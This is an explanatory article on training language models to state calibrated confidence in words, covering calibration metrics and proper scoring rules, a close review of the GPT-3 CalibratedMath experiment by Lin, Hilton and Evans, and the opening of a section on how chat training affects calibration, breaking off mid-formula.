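# Teaching language models to state calibrated confidence in words

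## What calibrated confidence means and how it is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When it answers a question, it can also say how likely the answer is to be right, using a number or phrase such as "61%", "fairly sure" or "medium confidence". This is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence or verbalized probability. Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that about 61 of every 100 answers marked "61%" are correct. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) say in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on arithmetic problems.

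The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting and is much older than language models. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains on about 80% of those days. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one dry day doesn't show that an 80% forecast was wrong. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so the forecaster slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that range. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of check to neural networks that classify images and documents, and found the opposite error, with confidence often well above accuracy.

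### Where a confidence figure can come from

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a question $x$, is therefore a product:

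$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly answers "What is 952 − 55?" with 897. There are four ways to attach a confidence to that answer.

The *token probability* is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to an answer string such as "897". It needs no training and no second question, but many companies do not let outsiders see it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had this problem with commercial chat models in *Just Ask for Calibration*, so they used a *sampled probability* instead. They asked the model the same question ten times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If seven of the ten runs end in 897, the sampled probability is 70%.

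To get a *True/False probability*, the researcher shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Lin and colleagues trained their version on answers labelled right or wrong and call it the "indirect logit". *Stated confidence* is the confidence the model writes out, such as "Confidence: 61%".

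Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Calling a model "calibrated" is therefore incomplete without specifying which kind of confidence is meant.

### Why token probability is not the probability of being right

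A token probability applies to a particular string of characters, but a person who asks how sure the model is wants to know about the claim, which can be worded in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, it is seriously unsure. If it instead gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, it has put 0.9 on Paris. Anyone who read only the probability of the top string would report 50% in both cases.

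Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in the title of their paper, *Surface Form Competition*. Probabilities must sum to one, so any probability assigned to "PC" is unavailable to "computer", even when both are correct. Length also lowers an answer's probability, because each extra token multiplies it by another number below one. An answer of five tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.59, and one of ten such tokens has 0.35, though the longer answer may claim nothing more. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has worked in experiments but has little theory behind it.

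The problem goes away when each answer can be written in only one way. In a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the whole answer is one token, and Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated in that format. They did not expect the same if the model had to produce the answer without seeing the options, because "Washington" would then share its probability with "George Washington, the first US president".

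For open questions the natural repair is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning. If $c$ is the set of those wordings,

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can list every wording, so researchers sample answers and group them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one group when a second, smaller model judges that each implies the other. They checked 300 of these judgments by hand and found about 93% correct on one set of questions and 95% on another. In an example of a grouping mistake from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so marked a model as uncertain about a date that it had got right. Lin and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that the sum may have no clear meaning for a complex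 claim, because the claim has so many possible paraphrases and the boundary around them is so vague.

When sampled answers can be grouped by meaning, the resulting probabilities can be surprisingly well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured the sampled probability of the most common meaning in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was not reliable in models trained further as assistants, or in base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers propose that base models become calibrated because of their training objective. Suppose a base model gives 70% probability to its most likely meaning on a group of questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time.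 Moving some probability to other meanings would improve its predictions, and training should already have found such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before the first word, which meaning its answer is likely to have. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument in full and rely on weaker theorems and experiments for the others.

Even with perfect grouping by meaning, sampling measures only how consistently a model answers. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer in all ten samples, for a sampled probability of 100%. Sampled probability can also be too low when a question has several correct answers. For example, one of the GPT-3 test questions is to name any prime number below 208, of which there are 46. A model that spread its answers evenly over all 46 would always be right, but each answer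 would have a probability of about 2%. Grouping by meaning does not help, because 7 and 11 have different meanings. A True/False probability or a stated confidence can handle such a question, because either can refer directly to whether the answer is correct.

Users can also see stated confidence, whereas they have no access to logits, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress. Most software that passes one model's output to another has no access to logits either. If a model can write its confidence, users can ask how sure it is and choose the scale for its answer. Lin and colleagues connect stated confidence to honesty. They call a model honest if it can put into words everything it represents internally and does not misrepresent it, so an honest model should be able to report its uncertainty about an answer. They add that good calibration would not prove that a model is reporting its own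 uncertainty, since it could be imitating a well-calibrated speaker.

### The formulas

Write $p$ for the confidence attached to an answer, from any of the four sources. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \in [0,1].$$

With a finite number of answers, few or none will share exactly the same value of $p$. The usual remedy is to sort answers into bins by confidence and to compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, averages these gaps and weights each bin by its size. For $N$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

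$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the standard version, which Guo and colleagues use, the bins have equal width: 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Lin and colleagues instead choose $K$ bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so the weights drop out. They call the result the *mean absolute deviation calibration error*, or MAD:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \bigl|\text{acc}(b_i) - \text{conf}(b_i)\bigr|.$$

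A related but cruder figure is *overconfidence*, the average confidence minus the accuracy over the whole set, when that difference is positive.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it while working at the US Weather Bureau. With $o_i = 1$ for a correct answer and $o_i = 0$ for a wrong one, it is the mean squared difference

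$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lin and colleagues call the same quantity mean squared error (MSE). Lower scores are better, and a model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, asks whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Take one correct and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $p^+$ and $p^-$. Then

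$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-).$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The term for ties matters for stated confidence because a model may write the same percentage many times. Without it, a model that always gave the same number would score 0 instead of 0.5.

The names of these metrics are less settled than their formulas. Kadavath and colleagues report an ECE that uses ten equally filled bins and is really the MAD. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, and their "AUC", unlike AUROC, measures accuracy against the share of questions answered. Figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable even under the same label, though comparisons within one paper are usually safe.

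All of these metrics need only a confidence for each answer and whether the answer was correct, and most benchmarks could supply both. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Ten answers, scored

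Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence for six of them and gets four right, and it states 60% for the other four and gets two right. Accuracy is 67% in the 90% bin, a gap of 0.233, and 50% in the 60% bin, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.18. Because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, the ECE equals the model's overconfidence, which is the difference between its average stated confidence of 78% and its overall accuracy of 60%. Using two bins of five answers each, the MAD is also 0.18.

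The Brier score is the average squared error. At 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared errors add up to 2.70, so the score is 0.27. AUROC compares each of the 6 right answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong one in 4, and the two are tied in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 6) / 24 = 0.58, slightly better than chance.

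A second model writes "60%" after every answer and also gets six out of ten right. Its confidence equals its accuracy in its only bin, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.24 and its AUROC is 0.5. It beats the first model on two of the three measures, although its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to trust. An invented third case shows the reverse, with a model that states 95% for six right answers and 90% for four wrong ones.

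| Ten answers, six right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for six (four right), 60% for four (two right) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% for the six right, 90% for the four wrong | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Low calibration error therefore does not show that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%, which gives it a perfect ECE. A high AUROC does not show that the stated percentages are accurate. The third model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but every answer it gives with "90%" confidence is wrong.

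The results in the table also depend to some extent on the choice of bins. The third model's ECE drops from 0.39 to 0.33 when five equal-width bins are used instead of ten, because its 90% and 95% confidence values then fall into the same bin. Using bins with equal numbers of answers causes a different problem when confidence values repeat. Ten answers that all have 60% confidence can be split into two bins of five in many ways, and the MAD can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4 depending on how the right answers are divided between the bins.

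The Brier score mixes both qualities, and it is possible to take them apart. Following the decomposition in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), let $n_k$ be the number of answers with stated confidence $c_k$, and $a_k$ the share of them that are right. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, a_k(1 - a_k).$$

The left-hand sum is the calibration loss. The right-hand sum, the refinement loss, is large when right and wrong answers carry the same number. The first model's Brier score of 0.27 splits into a calibration loss of 0.037 and a refinement loss of 0.233, while the constant model's 0.24 is all refinement loss. So the first model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Replacing its "90%" with 67% and its "60%" with 50% would lower its Brier score to 0.233, just below the constant model's. Such relabelling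 removes calibration loss, but it cannot separate answers that share a number.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that such rules encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let $q$ be the true probability that an answer is correct and $p$ the stated one. The expected score is

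$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The model's stated confidence $p$ does not affect $q(1-q)$, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = q$. If the true probability $q$ is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the unsquared distance, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would score better by exaggerating. The choice of score therefore matters once training rewards a model for its stated confidence.

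Lin and colleagues note that their MAD is not a proper scoring rule, and the ECE is not one either. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, and can tell which are which. Over a large number of questions, its ECE is zero whether it states 90% and 30% accordingly or 60% for every question. Its Brier score is 0.15 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

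## The GPT-3 arithmetic experiment

GPT-3 could state its confidence in an answer without being trained to. In *GPT-3 Nonfiction*, Gwern Branwen (2020) gave it a prompt with instructions and a few worked examples, and it expressed uncertainty about simple trivia questions of the same kind. Lin and colleagues credit this trial as a precursor to their own work, in which they trained the model, scored its calibration and tested it on questions unlike those in its training set. In their May 2022 preprint, they claimed to be the first to show a model expressing calibrated confidence in words, but the abstract of the journal version, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, omits this claim.

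Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans worked at the University of Oxford, and Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI. They used "davinci", the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), through OpenAI's public API.

Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic because GPT-3's ability at it differs so much from a person's. GPT-3 outscored most people on a computer security quiz, yet it was much worse than people at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7. The human writing that GPT-3 learned from is therefore a poor guide to which questions it will get wrong, and a model that copied human expressions of confidence would be badly calibrated. Arithmetic is also practical because a program can generate the questions, mark the answers and make the questions harder by adding digits. Lin and colleagues also tried two smaller models, GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but these were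 unsuitable because they did so badly that stating 0% confidence for every question would have been reasonably well calibrated.

### CalibratedMath

The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks in three groups. Most tasks have sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and in how the numbers are written ("1000" or "1,000"), so that some are predictably harder for GPT-3 than others.

| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example questions |
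|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? What is 25% of 1024? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? Name two numbers that sum to 25? |

In the main experiment, GPT-3 was trained on Add-subtract questions and tested on the other two groups. Multi-answer questions involve new concepts, such as prime numbers, and each has several right answers. They are also much easier for GPT-3, whose median accuracy was 65% on Multi-answer and 21% on Add-subtract, so confidence carried over unchanged from training would be much too low. Multiply-divide questions have a single right answer, as in training, and GPT-3 did slightly worse on them than on Add-subtract.

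Lin and colleagues wanted to improve the calibration of GPT-3's confidence without changing its arithmetic. They collected its answers before any training and kept them fixed, so every method in the study assigned confidence to the same set of right and wrong answers.

### Average accuracy as the training target

Training a model to write "61%" after an answer requires a target percentage for each training example. An individual answer is only right or wrong, and nobody can observe the probability that it is correct. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type as a proxy for that probability.

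For each of the 109 Add-subtract sub-tasks, the researchers had GPT-3 answer 100 random questions, taking the most probable token at every step. They used the percentage of correct answers as the target confidence for every question in the sub-task. If GPT-3 got 61 of 100 questions right, all 100 became training examples with the target "61%", including the 39 it got wrong. This gave roughly 10,000 training examples, each made up of a question, GPT-3's answer and a target. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained it further, on these examples to write the target after the answer.

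A sample prompt in the paper's appendix shows what such targets look like:

| Question | GPT-3's answer | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is 57368 rounded to the nearest 100? | 57,400 (right) | 19% |
| What is 7 less than 58? | 51 (right) | 44% |
| What is 877 + 47? | 924 (right) | 59% |
| What is 517 − 898? | −381 (right) | 67% |
| What is 247 less than 4895? | 2352 (wrong) | 0% |

The target depends only on the type of question. If GPT-3 had answered 925 to the third question, the target would still have been 59%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor targets. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3, even if its confidence in this answer is high. In slides about the study, they call the target a "proxy objective", because the final test compares confidence with whether each answer was right.

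They show how the proxy can mislead with a sub-task of two questions, one answered correctly and one not, so the target for both is 50%. If the model can tell which answer is right and states 100% for it and 0% for the other, its mean squared error (MSE, the Brier score) is zero, which is perfect, but it misses both targets. Further training would push it towards 50% for each answer and raise its MSE to 0.25.

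The same effect can be written out for a sub-task of any size. Let $\hat p$ be GPT-3's accuracy on the sub-task, $p$ the confidence the model states for an answer, and $o$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Averaged over the sub-task,

$$\text{MSE} = \overline{(p-\hat p)^2} + \hat p(1-\hat p) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p,o).$$

The first term is the squared distance from the target, which training reduces. The second is fixed. The covariance in the last term is positive when the model states higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones within the same sub-task. A positive covariance lowers the MSE, but a model that matches its targets exactly has a covariance of zero because it states the same confidence for every question in the sub-task.

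After a while, the MSE on the training questions stopped falling or began to rise, although the model was still getting closer to its targets. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the training set. They chose this stopping point without looking at the test groups.

### Results on the two test groups

Lin and colleagues compared stated percentages with three alternatives. The first was GPT-3's token probability for its answer, corrected for length. The second was their fine-tuned True/False probability, which used the same kind of training sample. The third used the same percentage for every test question, chosen because it gave the lowest MSE on the training group.

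The scores below are multiplied by 100, so an MSE of 22.0 is a Brier score of 0.22. MAD is the calibration error over bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Lower is better for both MSE and MAD.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages (fine-tuned) | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability (no training) | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
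| True/False probability (fine-tuned) | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated percentages had by far the best scores on Multi-answer but the worst on Multiply-divide. Token probability and True/False probability both had a clearly lower MSE on Multiply-divide, and the constant guess had a slightly lower MSE and less than half the MAD. Lin and colleagues say stated confidence generalizes "reasonably well" to both groups, which is generous for Multiply-divide. They point out that it was easy for a constant guess to score well there because GPT-3's accuracy on Multiply-divide was close to its accuracy in training.

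The constant guess also helps show where the advantage on Multi-answer came from. A constant has only one bin, so its MAD is the distance between the guess and the actual accuracy. Squaring that distance gives the part of its MSE that comes from guessing at the wrong level. On Multi-answer this part is 0.311², or 9.7 points. Subtracting it leaves 24.4, the score of someone who knew GPT-3's average accuracy in advance and stated it for every question. Stated percentages scored 22.0, only slightly better.

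So most of the gain over the constant guess could have come from a general rise in confidence. That rise would still be an achievement, because the training set gave no sign that GPT-3 would find questions about primes and multiples easier. But the gain is weaker evidence that the model could tell which of its Multi-answer responses were right. The same calculation for Multiply-divide gives 14.6, so the stated percentages, which scored 15.5, did worse there than a single well-chosen number would have.

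Even on Multi-answer, the model's confidence rose too little, and it remained underconfident. Part of the reason may be that the fine-tuned model seemed able to write only percentages that had appeared as targets. The most common accuracies in the training group were close to zero, so high percentages were scarce among the targets.

The two other methods did badly on Multi-answer for different reasons. Token probability is too low when a question has many right answers, as with the primes below 208. True/False probability avoids that problem, but Lin and colleagues think it probably overfitted, fitting the training group too closely. They had no equivalent signal for when to stop training this method, because its training labels were already the individual outcomes. Its poor score may therefore be due more to how they trained it than to any advantage of writing confidence out as text.

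On Multiply-divide, where each question has a single right answer, GPT-3's untrained token probability had the lowest MSE. The fine-tuned percentages would not have helped a user who had access to that probability on those questions.

### Five names instead of percentages

In another version, the model stated its confidence as one of five categories, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. For scoring, each category counted as the middle of its range: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Lin and colleagues first labelled the categories "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". They then tried "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", which worked very slightly better, and used these names for all the reported results.

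GPT-3 could therefore learn the task without the ordinary meanings of "low" and "high", since the examples alone could teach it that one name went with hard questions and another with easy ones. The five-category result shows that GPT-3 can sort answers by confidence, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-3 can use English expressions of doubt as people do.

Lin and colleagues say that the two versions perform similarly, but percentages scored better on Multi-answer, with an MSE of 22.0 against 29.0 for names. Names scored better on Multiply-divide, with an MSE of 12.7 against 15.5 and a MAD of 10.6 against 19.0. With names, stated confidence did beat the constant guess on Multiply-divide in MSE, although it still did worse than the token and True/False probabilities.

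Lin and colleagues also tried averaging the values of the model's most probable labels, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the single label it wrote. If the model gave equal probability to the 50% and 70% categories, for example, its confidence counted as 60%. On Multi-answer, this lowered the MSE of the names from 29.0 to 26.0 and barely changed that of the percentages, from 22.0 to 21.5. But averaging requires access to the model's token probabilities, which gives up one of the main attractions of stated confidence.

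### Training on the harder group

The results depend heavily on which group the model trains on. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Multiply-divide as the training group and tested on the other two.

| Source of confidence | Add-subtract MSE | Add-subtract MAD | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages (fine-tuned) | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Five names (fine-tuned) | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
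| Token probability (no training) | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| True/False probability (fine-tuned) | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Constant guess | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |

On Multi-answer, the MSE of stated percentages rose from 22.0 to 36.3, only slightly better than token probability. Their MAD was worse than that of both token probability and the constant guess. The five names scored best on Multi-answer, but their MSE of 30.5 was still well above the 24.4 that would result from always stating the true average accuracy. On Add-subtract, where difficulty changed little, all the fine-tuned methods did reasonably well.

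Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the range of targets. GPT-3 was so weak at multiplication and division that training targets above 50% were rare, while most Multi-answer tasks called for them. Stated confidence therefore followed the rise in accuracy from Add-subtract to Multi-answer, but mostly failed to follow the larger rise from multiplication and division to Multi-answer.

### Fifty examples in the prompt

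GPT-3 could also learn much of the task without fine-tuning. For every test question, Lin and colleagues put a new random selection of Add-subtract examples into the prompt, each with its target percentage, and let the model continue the pattern. They changed the selection each time because, when the examples were fixed, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence of the most recent one.

With only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated. Its calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model, which had trained on more than 2,500. The comparison slightly favours the prompted model, because Lin and colleagues used a weighted average of its five most probable tokens, while for the fine-tuned model they used the percentage it wrote.

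A prompt with 50 examples covers fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks and none of the test tasks. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned what makes an arithmetic problem difficult from so few examples. More likely, it already represented something related to its chances of being right, and the examples showed it that the task required this information.

### What GPT-3 might have learned

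Lin and colleagues tested three possible explanations for how a model could produce fairly well-calibrated percentages. The simplest is that it learned to write out its own token probability. They reject this as a full explanation because stated confidence did much better than token probability on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, the two methods' errors for each task and level of difficulty were also only moderately correlated. The errors of the percentage and five-name versions were highly correlated with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was not just copying its token probabilities, but it may still have used them along with other information.

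GPT-3 could also have picked up rules of thumb, such as "long numbers are hard". To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same Add-subtract targets, using only three features of each question: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether an answer was right from GPT-3's embedding of the question and answer, a list of numbers the network computes to represent the text.

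| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, five names | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Stated confidence, percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Logistic regression on surface features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

In their comparison with these two methods, Lin and colleagues list only one row for stated confidence, with the scores of the five-name version. That version clearly beats the surface features on Multiply-divide. On Multi-answer, its lead in MSE is only 29.0 to 29.7, though the gap in MAD is larger. The percentage version has a large lead on Multi-answer, but on Multiply-divide its MSE is lower and its MAD slightly higher than the surface features'.

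The logistic regression was also a weak baseline on Multi-answer. It had learned how difficult addition and subtraction were, but this was of little help because its training questions included nothing like "name any prime number". The paper fairly concludes that these particular heuristics cannot fully explain the results. GPT-3 could still have relied on richer ones, such as treating questions with many acceptable answers as easy.

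Lin and colleagues favour a different explanation, that fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to use features it already had. Their most direct evidence is the linear probe, whose MSE of 14.0 on Multiply-divide was close to that of the five names and clearly better than that of the surface features. They also projected the embeddings of Multiply-divide questions and answers into two dimensions. After training, the projection separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. On Multi-answer, however, the probe had the highest MSE in the table.

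Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative. One reason for caution is that the embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, although the researchers expect the original model to give similar results. Another is that a probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it when writing a percentage. Testing that requires examining a model's internal activity as it states its confidence, which later interpretability studies did.

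### Honesty and imitation

What GPT-3 learned matters to Lin and colleagues because they link stated confidence to honesty. Their slides distinguish a truthful model, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which says something if and only if it believes it. A model with mistaken beliefs could therefore be honest without being truthful.

Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so Lin and colleagues treat calibration over a diverse set of questions as evidence that a model's stated confidence is honest. They concede that the model could instead be imitating a well-calibrated speaker, but consider this unlikely if it does well on diverse questions after this kind of training. Arithmetic strengthens their case because no person makes the same mistakes as GPT-3, so the model has nobody suitable to imitate.

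This answers the worry about copying people, but a model could also be calibrated in another way without reporting its own uncertainty. The training targets describe GPT-3's accuracy as an outside observer would measure it. A teacher who had marked thousands of GPT-3's sums could learn that it gets about 60% of a certain type right, and could then state well-calibrated confidence in its answers without any access to its internal state. The fine-tuned model may have learned to do the same. In a footnote, Kadavath and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiments, in which they trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. They note that a model might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether it knows the answer itself.

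The choice of target makes this concern more serious for GPT-3. If the model is sure that 10 × 10 is 100 but the target for two-digit multiplication is 20%, training teaches it to state less confidence than it has. Matching the target conflicts with honest reporting whenever the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a sub-task.

Comparing answers within a sub-task would therefore be a better test of the honesty claim. A model that has learned only how difficult each type of question is will state about the same confidence for every answer in a sub-task, while one that draws on its uncertainty about each particular answer should state higher confidence in the correct ones. The published MSE and MAD scores cannot distinguish these two cases because they combine all the sub-tasks in a group.

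The decision to stop training early hints that the model had distinguished some right answers from wrong ones within the same sub-task. If the MSE rises while the model moves closer to its targets, then by the formula given earlier the covariance must be shrinking, so further training must be removing a distinction the model had made. This is only a hint, because Lin and colleagues report that the MSE "flattens or increases", and flattening is weaker evidence than a rise. Fine-tuning also does not minimize exactly the squared distance in the formula.

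Another approach is to compare the confidence a model states with its own behaviour instead of with the right answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) look at how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. They report that even strong models often give different answers while hedging too little, or in ways that do not match the variation.

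### The wider aim and the limits of the study

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Lin, Hilton and Evans connect the experiment to Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a project of the Alignment Research Center. The project's aim is to find ways to get a model to report what it represents internally, even when people can't check the report. Lin and colleagues want this because if an honest model had a misinformed or malign internal state, it could tell people, who could then act on the information.

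Confidence in arithmetic is a convenient small version of this problem because every answer can be checked. Calibration matters most when users can't verify the answer and would have to rely on the model's confidence, as with the economic forecasts and open problems in science and mathematics that Lin and colleagues mention. Training is possible only on questions with known answers, so the method is useful for these purposes only if calibration carries over to very different questions. The study's evidence on this comes from Multi-answer and Multiply-divide, where the results were mixed.

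Lin and colleagues say their test of this was limited. GPT-3's accuracy changed a great deal between training and testing, but the content and format of the questions did not, since all were short arithmetic problems. They suggest trying other subjects, such as history and biology, and other formats, such as conversation, long answers and forecasting. They also want tests on other models, especially ones that start with a better grasp of probability.

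Lin and colleagues also regard their training method, supervised fine-tuning, as a compromise. They chose it because it was easier to carry out through OpenAI's interface, but they call reinforcement learning more principled and flexible. Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each output, so it could use a proper scoring rule to score every stated confidence against the actual outcome. The model would no longer need an average accuracy as its target, and it could receive the full reward for stating high confidence in 10 × 10 = 100.

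## Stated confidence compared with answer probabilities in chat models

Lin and colleagues trained a base model, but within a year most people were using chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers commonly build these from base models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Several studies found that this training damages the calibration of a model's answer probabilities, which raised the question of whether a chat model's stated confidence might be a better guide to its accuracy.

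### What chat training does to answer probabilities

Much of the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several question sets, including MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option. When models judged whether their own answers were true or false, their probabilities tended to stay near 50% without examples in the prompt, but were reasonably well calibrated with them.

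OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after chat training. For each question in a subset of MMLU, OpenAI took the probability that GPT-4 gave to each answer letter from A to D, sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the accuracy in each bin. The report calls the pre-trained model "highly calibrated" and says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Outsiders know little about that training, so they can't tell which part of it worsened calibration. Tian and colleagues found that answer probabilities were also generally worse calibrated in the chat version of Meta's open model Llama-2-70B than in its base version.

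The usual explanation is that pretraining and RLHF reward different things. If 60% of the relevant texts continue one way and 40% another, a base model predicts best by assigning those same probabilities. RLHF rewards a model for the answers it produces, so the model gets the most reward by always giving the highest-rated answer. Tian and colleagues say that this shifts probability towards the most preferred answers, so the probabilities match less closely how often each answer occurs.

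A short calculation shows how this can produce overconfidence. The standard form of RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

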